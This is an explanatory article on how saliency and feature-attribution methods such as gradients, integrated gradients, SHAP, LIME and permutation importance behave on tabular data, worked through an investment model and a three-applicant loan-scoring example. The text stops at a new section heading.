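# Input-dependent attributions: what saliency methods say about tables, sequences and other non-image data

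## What attribution methods measure, and how global importance differs

An attribution method takes one prediction of a machine-learning model and gives each input feature a numerical score for how it affected that prediction. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the letters of a DNA sequence or the columns of a table. The prediction may be a price, a probability or a score for one class. Many people call these techniques saliency methods, after the heatmaps that researchers lay over photographs to mark the high-scoring pixels.

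An attribution score applies to one input. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write an attribution method as a function g(f, x) of the model f and the input x, so the scores may change when x changes, even if the model stays the same. This is easy to see with image heatmaps, because the pixel in the top left corner is sky in one photograph and roof in another. It is easier to miss in tables, where the income column holds incomes in every row. A score of 0.3 beside income describes one applicant, but a reader can easily mistake it for the importance of income to the model overall. How much the scores change between inputs, and what the change means, depend on what the method computes.

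### Slope and contribution in a linear model

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use one that predicts an investor's total capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

An extra dollar in the first investment adds 1.05 dollars to the total, and an extra dollar in the second adds 10, whatever the investor already holds. If someone has 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the model predicts a total of 115,000 dollars, with 105,000 from the first investment and 10,000 from the second. (The paper misprints the last figure as 1,000, but its total requires 10,000.) By slope, the second investment matters nearly ten times as much as the first, but by contribution the first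 matters more. Both rankings are correct, since an investor needs the slopes to decide where to put the next dollar, while an accountant needs the contributions to explain the total.

A second investor has the reverse holdings, 1,000 dollars in the first and 100,000 in the second. The slopes are still 1.05 and 10, but the contributions are now 1,050 and 1,000,000. In a linear model, then, a feature's coefficient is the same for every row, but its contribution, the coefficient times the value, varies with the value. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) notes that linear coefficients are the partial derivatives of the output, and so are a global attribution. In a nonlinear model, including one with feature interactions, the slopes also vary from row to row.

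### Slopes: the plain gradient and SmoothGrad

For a model of any smooth shape, the counterpart of a coefficient is the partial derivative of the output with respect to one feature, with the others held still, at the row in question:

gᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The list of these derivatives is the gradient. Each entry measures how steeply the output would change if that feature moved slightly from its current value. These slopes can vary from input to input. For example, the gradient of f = x₁·x₂ is (x₂, x₁), so the slope for the first feature equals the value of the second and changes sign when the second feature does.

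Gradients are quick to compute because deep-learning libraries already calculate derivatives to train networks, which is why *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) ranks gradient-based methods as the fastest and most straightforward. Comparing gradients between columns takes more care, because a derivative depends on the column's units. Recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars makes its derivative a thousand times larger without changing any prediction. Analysts therefore usually standardise the columns (subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation), so that each gradient measures the change in output per standard deviation of the input.

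The name "saliency map" comes from computer vision. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) ranks the pixels of a given photograph by their influence on a network's score for one class. If the score were linear, the size of each weight would rank its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it with a linear function whose weights are the derivatives at that image. One backward pass computes all of them. Simonyan and colleagues took their absolute values, kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel, and called the result an image-specific class saliency map. Absolute values suited their purpose, which was to find the pixels that need the least change to affect the score most, but they discard the sign, so a reader can't tell whether a feature pushes the score up or down.

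Simonyan and colleagues acknowledged earlier work that used a similar technique, partly on tabular data. In that work, *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined the "explanation vector" of a data point, for a two-class problem, as the gradient of the predicted class probability at that point. One of their examples is the Iris table, which has four measurements for each of 150 flowers. They used a classifier to separate the species *Iris versicolor* from two others, *setosa* and *virginica*, and looked at the gradients on 50 test flowers. Petal length and width mattered most. Because *setosa* petals are smaller than *versicolor* petals and *virginica* petals are larger, petal size distinguishes the two species from *versicolor* in opposite directions, and no single signed score could describe both.

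Baehrens and colleagues' larger experiment used 6,512 chemical compounds, each a row of counts for 142 molecular substructures, with a label for whether the compound causes mutations in DNA. They trained a Gaussian process classifier (a smooth probabilistic model) on 2,000 compounds and computed gradients for the other 4,512. Nine of ten substructures that chemists knew to be toxic showed positive gradients, and all five known to counteract toxicity showed negative ones. But the gradient for the epoxide group differed between steroids and other compounds. It was just below zero for almost all steroids that contain the group and positive for almost all other compounds that do. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that epoxides do not make steroids mutagenic, so this variation between rows reflected chemistry that the model had learned, which a single score per column would have hidden.

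Some variation deserves less respect. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, followed the derivatives of an image classifier for one pixel along a very short line, from a photograph to a copy that no human could tell apart from it. The classifier labelled every image on the line correctly, yet the derivatives swung widely. Their conjecture is that much of the speckle in saliency maps consists of such local wiggles, which training gives no reason to smooth out. SmoothGrad averages them away:

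ĝᵢ(x) = (1/m) · Σₖ gᵢ(x + εₖ)

Each of the m terms is a plain gradient at a copy of the input with fresh Gaussian noise εₖ added. Their average measures how steep the output is overall near this input, and it depends on the number of copies and the amount of noise. On photographs, Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50 copies and preferred noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, but they judged by eye and found that the best noise level depended on the image. These findings give little guidance for a table, where noise of that size can turn a count of two children into 2.4.

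### Contributions: baselines, completeness and integrated gradients

To state how much of a prediction an applicant's income accounts for, we have to choose what to compare that income with, such as zero, the average or another applicant's income. The reference input is called the baseline and is usually written x′. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common choices as a row of zeros, the mean of the data, rows sampled from the training set, and references designed for the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. Different baselines give different attributions. In a table, a row of zeros can also describe an unrealistic case, such as a borrower aged zero with no income.

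The cheapest estimate of a contribution copies the linear case and multiplies slope by value:

xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this product, gradient × input, as a first-order Taylor approximation of the effect of setting the input to zero. It estimates how much the value added to the output compared with zero, assuming the slope stays constant between the two. Units now cancel, because switching from dollars to thousands of dollars multiplies the slope by a thousand and divides the value by a thousand. But the result now depends on where zero is. In a standardised table, zero is the column mean, so the formula compares each row with the average row.

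Any feature whose value is zero receives a score of zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if an image format codes black as 0, this kind of map can't highlight a black ball on a white background. Similarly, in tabular data, an applicant with no past defaults gets a score of zero for the defaults column, even though that clean record may have decided the case.

A stricter standard for contributions is completeness, the requirement that they add up to the difference they are meant to explain:

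a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". If a model prices one customer's insurance at 200 euros more than the baseline customer's, the columns' attributions sum to 200 euros, and a column with a score of 50 accounts for 50 euros of the difference.

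The plain gradient has no such property. In the investment model the two slopes sum to 11.05, while the output at the input exceeds the output at zero by 115,000. A tiny network shows a worse failure. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU(z), the most common building block of modern networks, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2. The output has risen by 1, and x, the only feature there is, must be responsible. But the slope at x = 2 is zero, so the plain gradient is 0, and gradient × input is 2 · 0 = 0. Saturation of this sort is common. A classifier that assigns a probability very close to 1 sits on just such a plateau, which means that the gradient of the probability can be smallest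 for the predictions that the model makes most firmly.

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients, collects slopes along the whole way from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from baseline to input. The integral is the average slope along that line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature moves. In the tiny network, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. The distance is 2, which gives an attribution of 1, the correct value. The method measures how much of the change in output between baseline and input accumulated through each feature. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, completeness always holds if the model is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, and networks built from ReLUs,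 sigmoids and pooling steps meet this condition. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral.

### SHAP and LIME

SHAP reaches completeness by another route, with no derivatives at all. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payout among players. Imagine revealing an applicant's features one at a time and tracking the output that one would expect given what has come to light so far. Each feature gets credit for the shift that occurs when it appears. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all orders:

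φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the size of the set. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The function v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The resulting numbers sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. Each number is the change in expected output when that feature's value is revealed, averaged over all orders in which the features can be revealed.

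For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its mean. An investor whose second holding is below average therefore gets a negative score for it, even though its coefficient is +10 for everyone.

With 20 columns, the formula covers more than half a million sets S for each feature, so software approximates the result or exploits the structure of the model, as *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) does for models made of decision trees. The result also depends on what "known" means. Sarpong and Commey distinguish a conditional version, which averages over rows that resemble the applicant in the known columns, from a marginal version, which fills the unknown columns from the data without regard to the known ones. The two agree only when the features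 are independent. Suppose a model uses income and ignores education. The conditional version still gives education credit, because learning someone's education changes the income we expect them to have, and hence the output we expect. The marginal version gives education zero credit but requires running the model on mismatched rows. Some of these rows are off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the data, and training never constrained the model's output on them.

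Completeness does not determine how to split credit when features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), where the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients give x₁ a credit of 1 and x₂ a credit of 0, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight path from baseline to input. Shapley values, computed against the same baseline, give each feature one half, because whichever feature is changed from its baseline second produces the whole rise. Both attributions satisfy completeness, since each sums to the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for integrated gradients but concede that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective", and it is hard to see what fact about the model could decide between them.

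LIME, the last of the common methods, replaces the model near one input with something simpler. It makes perturbed copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the outputs with more weight on the copies closest to the original. In Lundberg and Lee's statement of the objective, LIME picks the simple model h that minimises

L(f, h, π) + Ω(h)

where L is the squared disagreement between f and h on the copies, π is the weighting by closeness, and Ω is a penalty on complicated h. The coefficients of h are the attribution. They answer the question: which linear rule best imitates the model around this input? Whether a coefficient is a slope or a contribution depends on how one describes the copies. If the rule takes raw values, it is a slope averaged over a region. If it takes switches that mark each feature as kept or replaced, the more usual form, it estimates a contribution.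 Lundberg and Lee object that LIME sets L, π and Ω by rule of thumb, and that with those settings it can lose completeness. They also derive the one weighting that makes the regression return Shapley values, and their Kernel SHAP is exactly that: LIME's procedure with the weights changed.

### Why a decision tree has no useful gradient

Gradient-based methods require a differentiable model, and many models fitted to tables are not differentiable. A decision tree sorts rows by yes-or-no questions, such as whether income exceeds 40,000, and gives the same output to all rows with the same answers. For an applicant who earns 39,000, a slightly higher income doesn't change the output, so the slope is zero. At exactly 40,000 the output jumps, and there is no slope. The gradient for a feature is therefore zero almost everywhere, whether or not the tree uses that feature. Random forests and boosted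 trees have the same problem because they add many trees together, and a sum of step functions is also a step function.

Integrated gradients also fail. They average slopes that are all zero, so they return zero even when the output differs greatly between baseline and input. Completeness requires continuity, which the model lacks. SHAP and LIME avoid the problem because they use only the model's outputs.

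Baehrens and colleagues met the same obstacle with the Iris flowers, because their classifier, which labels each flower by a vote among its nearest neighbours, also has flat regions and jumps. They trained a smooth classifier to imitate it, with 3 per cent error, and differentiated the imitator. The gradient therefore describes the imitator, and is useful for explaining the original only to the extent that the two match. They thought trees were the only kind of classifier that already provided explanations of individual decisions, because anyone can read the questions along a row's path.

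### Global importance

All the scores so far are local attributions, meaning that they belong to one input. A global importance is one number per feature for a whole dataset. Ancona and colleagues use the same words differently, to distinguish two kinds of score that each belong to a single input. They call the plain gradient "local" because it concerns tiny changes, and gradient × input and integrated gradients "global" because they measure the full distance from a baseline. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) follows their usage and adds that the two kinds capture different aspects and need to be compared separately.

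Permutation importance is the most familiar global measure. Take a trained model and a set of rows with known outcomes, and record the model's error. Shuffle one column among the rows, so that each applicant gets some other applicant's income, and record the error again:

PIᵢ = error with column i shuffled − error on the intact data

Averaging over repeated shuffles makes the result more stable. For a linear model whose errors are uncorrelated with the features, the expected rise in squared error is 2·wᵢ²·Var(xᵢ), where Var is the variance, so importance depends on the column's spread as well as its coefficient. If every investor held 1,000 dollars in the second investment, its slope would still be 10, but its permutation importance would be zero.

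Another method deletes the column and trains a new model without it. The rise in error is called leave-one-covariate-out importance, and *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues, 2025) classes it with permutation importance among the global methods. It measures how much the column improves prediction when all the other columns are available. If two columns are nearly identical, a new model can use one in place of the other, so both score close to zero even if the original model relied on them heavily.

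Variance-based indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, drop the error and ask how much of the variation in the output a feature accounts for. The first-order index and the total index of feature i are

Sᵢ = Var(E[f(X) | Xᵢ]) / Var(f(X))

Tᵢ = E[Var(f(X) | all features except Xᵢ)] / Var(f(X))

The first-order index of Xᵢ is the share of the output's variance that knowing Xᵢ alone would remove. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if one knew every feature except Xᵢ. The two can differ when features interact. For example, when f = x₁·x₂ and the two features are independent with mean zero, both first-order indices are 0 and both total indices are 1, because neither feature helps predict f unless the other is also known. For a linear model with independent features, the two indices are equal and rank the columns exactly as the permutation formula above does.

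These measures take different ingredients, which is a good part of why they disagree.

| Measure | What it scores | What it needs besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | one row | the row |
| Integrated gradients | one row | the row and a baseline |
| SHAP | one row | the row and background data |
| Permutation importance | a dataset | rows with known outcomes |
| Leave-one-covariate-out | a dataset | rows with known outcomes, and retraining |
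| Sobol indices | a dataset | a distribution of inputs, no outcomes |

Permutation importance depends on the known outcomes, or labels, and a gradient does not, so the two can disagree about the same column. A linear model may fit a chance pattern in its training data and give a nonzero coefficient to a column of pure noise. The gradient for that column equals the coefficient in every row. On new rows, the column's permutation importance is about zero, because shuffling noise barely changes the error. The column is indeed of no use for prediction, but the model still uses it. Baehrens and colleagues made this distinction when they wrote that their explanations concern the label that the algorithm gives, whatever its error, so that even a poor classifier has decisions to explain.

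A global importance score also hides differences between regions of the data. In an example from Baehrens and colleagues, points of one class fill a triangle in the plane. Feature selection over the whole dataset correctly rates both coordinates as equally important. But along two of the triangle's edges, the classification depends almost entirely on one coordinate.

A recent study of mathematical data shows how far rankings can differ in practice. In *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants*, Robinson, Harichurn and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise homology spheres, a special class of three-dimensional shapes, from long series of integers. They then trained a second network to reproduce the classifier's scores from ten interpretable quantities, and ranked the ten. On the combined data, a gradient-based score put the determinant of the matrix that defines the shape first.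 Permutation importance left the determinant out of the top three and gave more weight to the matrix's eigenvalues. The gradient-based score weights hidden units by their gradients, so this is not a clean test of the plain gradient. The disagreement may also partly reflect a weakness that Robinson and colleagues describe, which is that permutation importance can underrate correlated features. A determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and four of the ten quantities summarise those eigenvalues, so a network without the determinant could recover much of it from them. On another task, telling two families of homology spheres apart, all the rankings agreed on the top feature.

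### Faithfulness

An attribution is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model does, and plausible to the extent that it looks right to a person. It can have one of these properties and completely lack the other. If a credit model relies on postcodes, an attribution that points to income will look plausible to a loan officer but misdescribe the model. Ancona and colleagues warn that judging attributions by inspection rewards methods that match human expectations and may penalise those that reflect the network better.

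Faithfulness is hard to test because, for most models, nobody knows the correct scores to compare with. Wang and colleagues point out that there are as many unknown scores as features but only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many sets of scores fit. Requiring completeness barely helps, because a method that always credited the entire difference from the baseline to the first column of the table would satisfy it.

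A popular substitute is deletion, which removes the features with the highest scores and counts a large change in the output in the attribution's favour. But a model needs some value in every column, and replacing several at once can create an off-distribution row. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the output may then change only because the row is unlike the network's training data. They found no empirical test that could distinguish between effects of the artificial input, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method, so they turned to axioms such as completeness.

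Deletion has a second weakness, even if every altered row is realistic, because the method that performs best can depend on how many features are deleted. Ancona and colleagues compared integrated gradients with occlusion, which sets one feature at a time to zero and records the change in output, on a network that reads handwritten digits. They deleted pixels in the order that each method recommended. Occlusion's ranking changed the output more at first, but integrated gradients' ranking changed it more after about 20 pixels. A lending rule that approves anyone with either a good salary or large savings shows why. For an applicant who has both, removing either one changes nothing but removing both reverses the decision, so no single pair of scores can add up to the correct effect in all three cases. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that scores from occlusion, gradient × input, integrated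 gradients and two related methods predict the effect of removing every possible set of features only if the model behaves linearly.

Disagreement between methods is therefore weak evidence against any one of them. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, and they conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Some of that disagreement is bound to arise because one method reports a slope and another a contribution, or because two methods measure contributions from different baselines. The rest may be error, but we can't tell how much from a correlation coefficient. Linear models are little help in identifying errors. Their coefficients give the right answer, but the contribution methods that Ancona and colleagues studied all return the same numbers for them.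 A test that distinguishes between these methods needs a nonlinear model whose workings the tester knows by some other means.

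## One loan model, three applicants: why attributions change with the input

A made-up loan model with two columns is nonlinear but still small enough to work out by hand. It scores an applicant from income i and debt d, both in units of 10,000 euros:

f(i, d) = 2i − 3·max(0, d − i)

The model adds two points for each unit of income and subtracts three for each unit by which debt exceeds income. Debt below income doesn't affect the score. Applicant A has an income of 3 and a debt of 1, B has an income of 1 and a debt of 2, and C has an income of 2 and a debt of 2.5. Their scores are 6, −1 and 2.5. The lender approves anyone with at least 2 points, so it declines only B.

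### Gradients and contributions for the three applicants

The model has a single bend, along the line where debt equals income. Where d ≤ i there is no penalty, the score is simply 2i, and the gradient is (2, 0). Where d > i the score is 2i − 3(d − i) = 5i − 3d, and the gradient is (5, −3). Income is worth more on this side because an extra unit earns its two points and also cancels three points of penalty. (Exactly on the line the derivative does not exist, and software has to pick a side. Here it picks (2, 0).)

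A's gradient is therefore (2, 0), while B and C both have the gradient (5, −3). A's gradient for debt is zero only near A's current debt, because the penalty would begin after A borrowed another 2 units.

Gradient × input gives (6, 0) for A, (5, −6) for B and (10, −7.5) for C. B and C no longer match, because C has twice B's income and a larger debt. Each pair sums to the applicant's score because doubling both income and debt doubles the score, but gradient × input does not guarantee this in general. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that for networks with this scaling property, gradient × input equals integrated gradients from a baseline of zero. If the penalty started only when debt exceeded income by half a unit, B would score 0.5, but its attributions would still be (5, −6), which sum to −1.

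For integrated gradients we need a baseline. Let the lender's average applicant, taken over all its past customers, have an income of 2 and a debt of 1, and so a score of 4. The straight path from that applicant to B is

i(α) = 2 − α,  d(α) = 1 + α,  with α running from 0 to 1.

Debt overtakes income at α = ½. The gradient is (2, 0) on the first half of the path and (5, −3) on the second, so the integral is just an average of two values:

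income: (1 − 2) · (½·2 + ½·5) = −3.5

debt: (2 − 1) · (½·0 + ½·(−3)) = −1.5

The two sum to −5, the difference between B's score and the average applicant's. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) automates this calculation for real networks built from ReLUs. Its method splits the path wherever the gradient changes and adds up the pieces, which gives the exact integral instead of the usual approximation.

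C has the same income as the average applicant, so only debt changes along C's path. The path crosses the line two-thirds of the way along, so debt's attribution is 1.5 · (⅓ · (−3)) = −1.5. Income's attribution is 0 because income stays at its baseline value, even though its gradient at C is 5. A's path never crosses the line, and A's attributions are (2, 0).

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 2.5) |
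| Score | 6 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Plain gradient | (2, 0) | (5, −3) | (5, −3) |
| Gradient × input | (6, 0) | (5, −6) | (10, −7.5) |
| Integrated gradients from (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (−3.5, −1.5) | (0, −1.5) |

B's income has an attribution of +5 in one row of the table and −3.5 in another. Both are correct because the first compares B's income with zero and the second compares it with the average, which is higher.

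### Permutation importance for the same three rows

*Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (2018) defines permutation importance as an average over all possible shuffles, of which three rows allow six. To keep the focus on the model, take its own scores as the true outcomes. The error before shuffling is then zero, and the rise in squared error is the squared change in score. Over the six shuffles each applicant receives each of the three incomes equally often, so it is enough to average over nine pairings:

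income: (20 + 74 + 37.25) / 9 ≈ 14.6

debt: (0 + 11.25 + 4.5) / 9 = 1.75

The terms in brackets are for A, B and C, in that order. B's score would rise from −1 to 6 with A's income and to 4 with C's, so B's term for income is 49 + 25 = 74. A's term for debt is 0 because A's income covers all three debts.

Some authors use a variant called model reliance, which leaves out the pairings in which a row keeps its own value. *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* (2022) shows that this variant differs from the full average only by a constant factor. Here it would give 21.9 and 2.6, with the same ratio between the columns.

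Income and debt now each have a single score, the same for every applicant. These scores still depend on the model and the rows in the table. If no debt in the table exceeded the lowest income, debt would score 0. The ranking also may not apply to an individual applicant. Income scores far higher than debt overall, but debt accounts for all of C's difference from the average applicant.

### Slopes that differ by region

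Attributions vary from row to row because the model's slope can differ between regions of the input space, features can interact, the input's own values can enter the attribution formula, and the baseline sets what those values are compared with.

The bend in the loan model comes from a ReLU, and a ReLU network has many such bends. Each hidden unit applies a ReLU to a weighted sum of its inputs, so for any one input it is either on (the sum passes through) or off (the output is zero). Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, call the full list of these states the activation pattern. As long as the pattern stays the same, each unit is either zero or linear, and the entire network reduces to one linear function. Its coefficients are

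w = w_L · D_L · W_{L−1} · … · D₁ · W₀

where W₀ to W_{L−1} are the weight matrices leading into the L hidden layers, w_L holds the output weights, and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on in its layer and a 0 for every unit that is off. The inputs that share a pattern fill a region with flat sides, and within it the gradient is constant. (For a classifier, this applies to the score before its conversion into a probability.) *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) builds on the same fact to give an exact linear classifier for each region. B and C have the same gradient because they are in the same region.

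Real networks have far more than two regions. A toy network in Sudjianto and colleagues' paper, with two inputs and six hidden units, already has 22. According to *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026), when the hidden layers are wider than the input, the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with both the number of inputs and the number of layers.

Sudjianto and colleagues counted how many of these regions contained data in a network with four layers of 40 units. They trained it on 80 per cent of 9,871 records of home-equity credit applicants, released by the credit-scoring company FICO. The roughly 7,900 training records fell into 7,423 regions, so the network had nearly one linear model per applicant. In 98.2 per cent of those regions, all the applicants had the same outcome, often because there was only one applicant.

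Sudjianto and colleagues merged neighbouring regions of the network that had similar coefficients and refitted a linear model to each group, which left a single logistic regression in place of 7,423 different gradients. Over 100 repetitions, the merging left 1.55 groups on average, and the merged models predicted slightly better than the networks, with a mean AUC (the chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter) of 0.805, against 0.800. Most of the variation in slope evidently didn't help prediction, so it doesn't show that credit risk works in 7,423 different ways. The network still contained that variation, however, so the differing gradients describe the network correctly.

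The home-lending example used a much smaller network, with two layers of five units. It had 62 regions, which were merged into three. Credit score and the ratio of loan to property value mattered most in the region that held 85 per cent of the loans. In a region where 90 per cent of borrowers defaulted, whether the borrower was already behind on payments mattered most. Here too the merged model predicted a little better than the original, so at least some differences between regions were worth keeping.

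### Interactions

A model can be nonlinear without any interaction between its features. If the loan penalty began at a fixed debt of 2, the slope for debt would depend only on debt. In the actual loan model, the penalty begins where debt exceeds income, so the effect of an extra unit of income depends on how much the applicant owes.

This makes B's shortfall hard to divide between income and debt. Going from the average applicant to B lowers income from 2 to 1 and raises debt from 1 to 2. The fall in income lowers the score by 2 points if debt is still 1, but by 5 if debt has already risen to 2. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) averages the two figures, which gives −3.5 for income. The same rule gives debt the average of 0 and −3, or −1.5. These are Shapley values with a single reference applicant as the baseline,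 and for B they happen to equal the integrated gradients. From a baseline of (1.5, 1), however, integrated gradients give B's income −2 and the Shapley rule gives it −1.75.

An interaction can also reverse the sign of a feature's attribution. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records from a formula in which a short credit history raises the risk of default for people who use less than about 18 per cent of their available credit, and lowers it for people who use more. One declined applicant had a credit history of more than 24 years, which added 0.40 to the log-odds of default relative to a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. Sudjianto and Burakov built this pattern into the simulation and do not present it as a fact about lending, but it is a good reason not to correct an attribution just because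 its sign looks wrong.

### The applicant's own values

Two people can get different leading reasons from the same model and baseline because their records differ. Nair and colleagues show this with a neural network trained on 50,000 simulated credit-card customers. They compared each of two declined applicants with the same baseline, the 75th percentile of every column. Before the comparison, they reversed credit age so that higher values meant a shorter history.

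The first applicant had a 29 per cent predicted chance of default. After Nair and colleagues grouped closely related columns, a short credit history accounted for 59 per cent of the difference in log-odds from the reference, and recent credit inquiries accounted for 36 per cent. The second applicant had an 86 per cent predicted chance of default, and overdue accounts accounted for 76 per cent of the difference. Like the reference, the first applicant had no overdue accounts and the second had no inquiries, so those features contributed nothing in those cases. The network's permutation importance, however, ranked credit age first for everyone.

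Their figures also show some effect of the changing slope. Before the grouping, credit age contributed 1.93 for the first applicant, who was 1.62 standardised units from the reference, and 1.57 for the second, who was 1.16 units away. That is about 1.19 per unit for the first and 1.34 for the second, whereas a linear model would have given both the same contribution per unit.

### The baseline

A third baseline for B could be an applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 1, who scores exactly 2, the pass mark. Against this baseline, B's income contributes 0 and B's debt contributes −3. So the main reason for B's rejection is low income if the lender compares B with the average applicant, and high debt if it compares B with someone who only just passed.

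American credit rules leave this choice to the lender. When a scoring system leads to a refusal, the lender must disclose the principal reasons or tell the applicant that they have a right to ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, allows the lender to find those reasons by comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people at or slightly above the pass mark, or for all applicants. It also allows other methods that produce substantially similar results.

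Sudjianto and Burakov found that, in simulated loan refusals, the choice of comparison group affected the leading reason more than the model's errors did. They explained each refusal twice, first against 50 random applicants who had narrowly passed, then against the 50 narrowly passing applicants who most resembled the declined one in the model's decision trees. The leading reason changed for 32 per cent of the refusals. When they kept the comparison group and replaced the fitted model with the true formula, it changed for only 7 per cent.

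In the most pronounced case, an applicant had one seriously overdue account and was using 53 per cent of a credit limit. Compared with the random group, the overdue account added 1.87 to the log-odds and credit use subtracted 0.07. Everyone in the similar group had also been overdue at some point, but they used only 27 per cent of their limits on average. Compared with that group, the overdue account added 0.61 and credit use added 1.14.

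*On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that the baseline significantly altered attributions on tabular data. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) warns that someone could choose a baseline to favour particular features. Sundararajan and colleagues advise picking a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions divide up the prediction itself. In the loan model, the applicant with no income and no debt has a score near zero, but a lender has little reason to compare B with such a person. The average applicant, who scores 4, is a more useful comparison.

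### When attributions stay the same

In a linear model, such as the investment model, contributions vary from row to row, but the plain gradient is the same for every row. None of the four sources of variation affects the gradient, because the model has one region and no interactions, and the plain gradient doesn't multiply by the input's value or use a baseline.

Whether a model is linear depends on which output you differentiate. Logistic regression is linear in the log-odds, so the gradient of the log-odds is constant. The gradient of the probability p is the coefficient times p(1 − p), which is a quarter of the coefficient at p = 0.5 and about a hundredth of it at p = 0.99. An analyst who switches from log-odds to probability will therefore see gradients vary from row to row, even though the model has one fixed coefficient per column.

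### What the numbers tell applicant B

The plain gradient for B is (5, −3), so an extra 0.1 of income would add 0.5 points to the score, and 0.1 less debt would add 0.3. The gradient doesn't show how far those rates hold. Reducing debt below 1 adds no more points, and each unit of income above 2 adds only two.

Gradient × input splits B's score of −1 into 5 for income and −6 for debt. The 5 doesn't show that B's income is low, because every positive income gets a positive number in this model. Clearing the debt would raise the score by 3 points rather than 6, because the penalty disappears once debt falls to the level of income.

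With the average applicant as the baseline, integrated gradients attribute −3.5 points to B's income and −1.5 to B's debt, which together account for the 5 points separating B from the average. By this measure, low income accounts for more of the gap than high debt does, but the attributions don't predict how much B's score would rise if either were brought to the average. Raising B's income to the average would recover all 5 points, and cutting B's debt to the average would recover 3. Those gains add up to 8 because each change removes the same 3-point penalty.

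The permutation scores, 14.6 for income and 1.75 for debt, show that the lender's scores for these three people depend much more on the income column than on the debt column. B can learn nothing about B's own application from them, since A and C would receive the same two numbers.

Readers easily infer more from such numbers than they support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit model's predictions. When an explanation lacked information the interviewees needed, they often filled the gap with their own assumptions without noticing. Xuan and colleagues also describe a reader who sees that a feature contributed negatively and concludes that it should be increased. If B borrowed more for this reason, each further unit of debt would lower B's score by 3 points. Some applicants cannot change their prediction. *Feature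 Responsiveness Scores* (2024) reports a case in which this was true of 22.2 per cent of the people denied a loan.

Even when read correctly, an attribution explains only the model's score. Whether a higher income would make B more likely to repay is a causal question, and Sarpong and Commey point out that analysts can use attributions to answer such questions only under assumptions about how the data arose, which they rarely state.

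## Simulated tables with known effects: sensitivity against contribution

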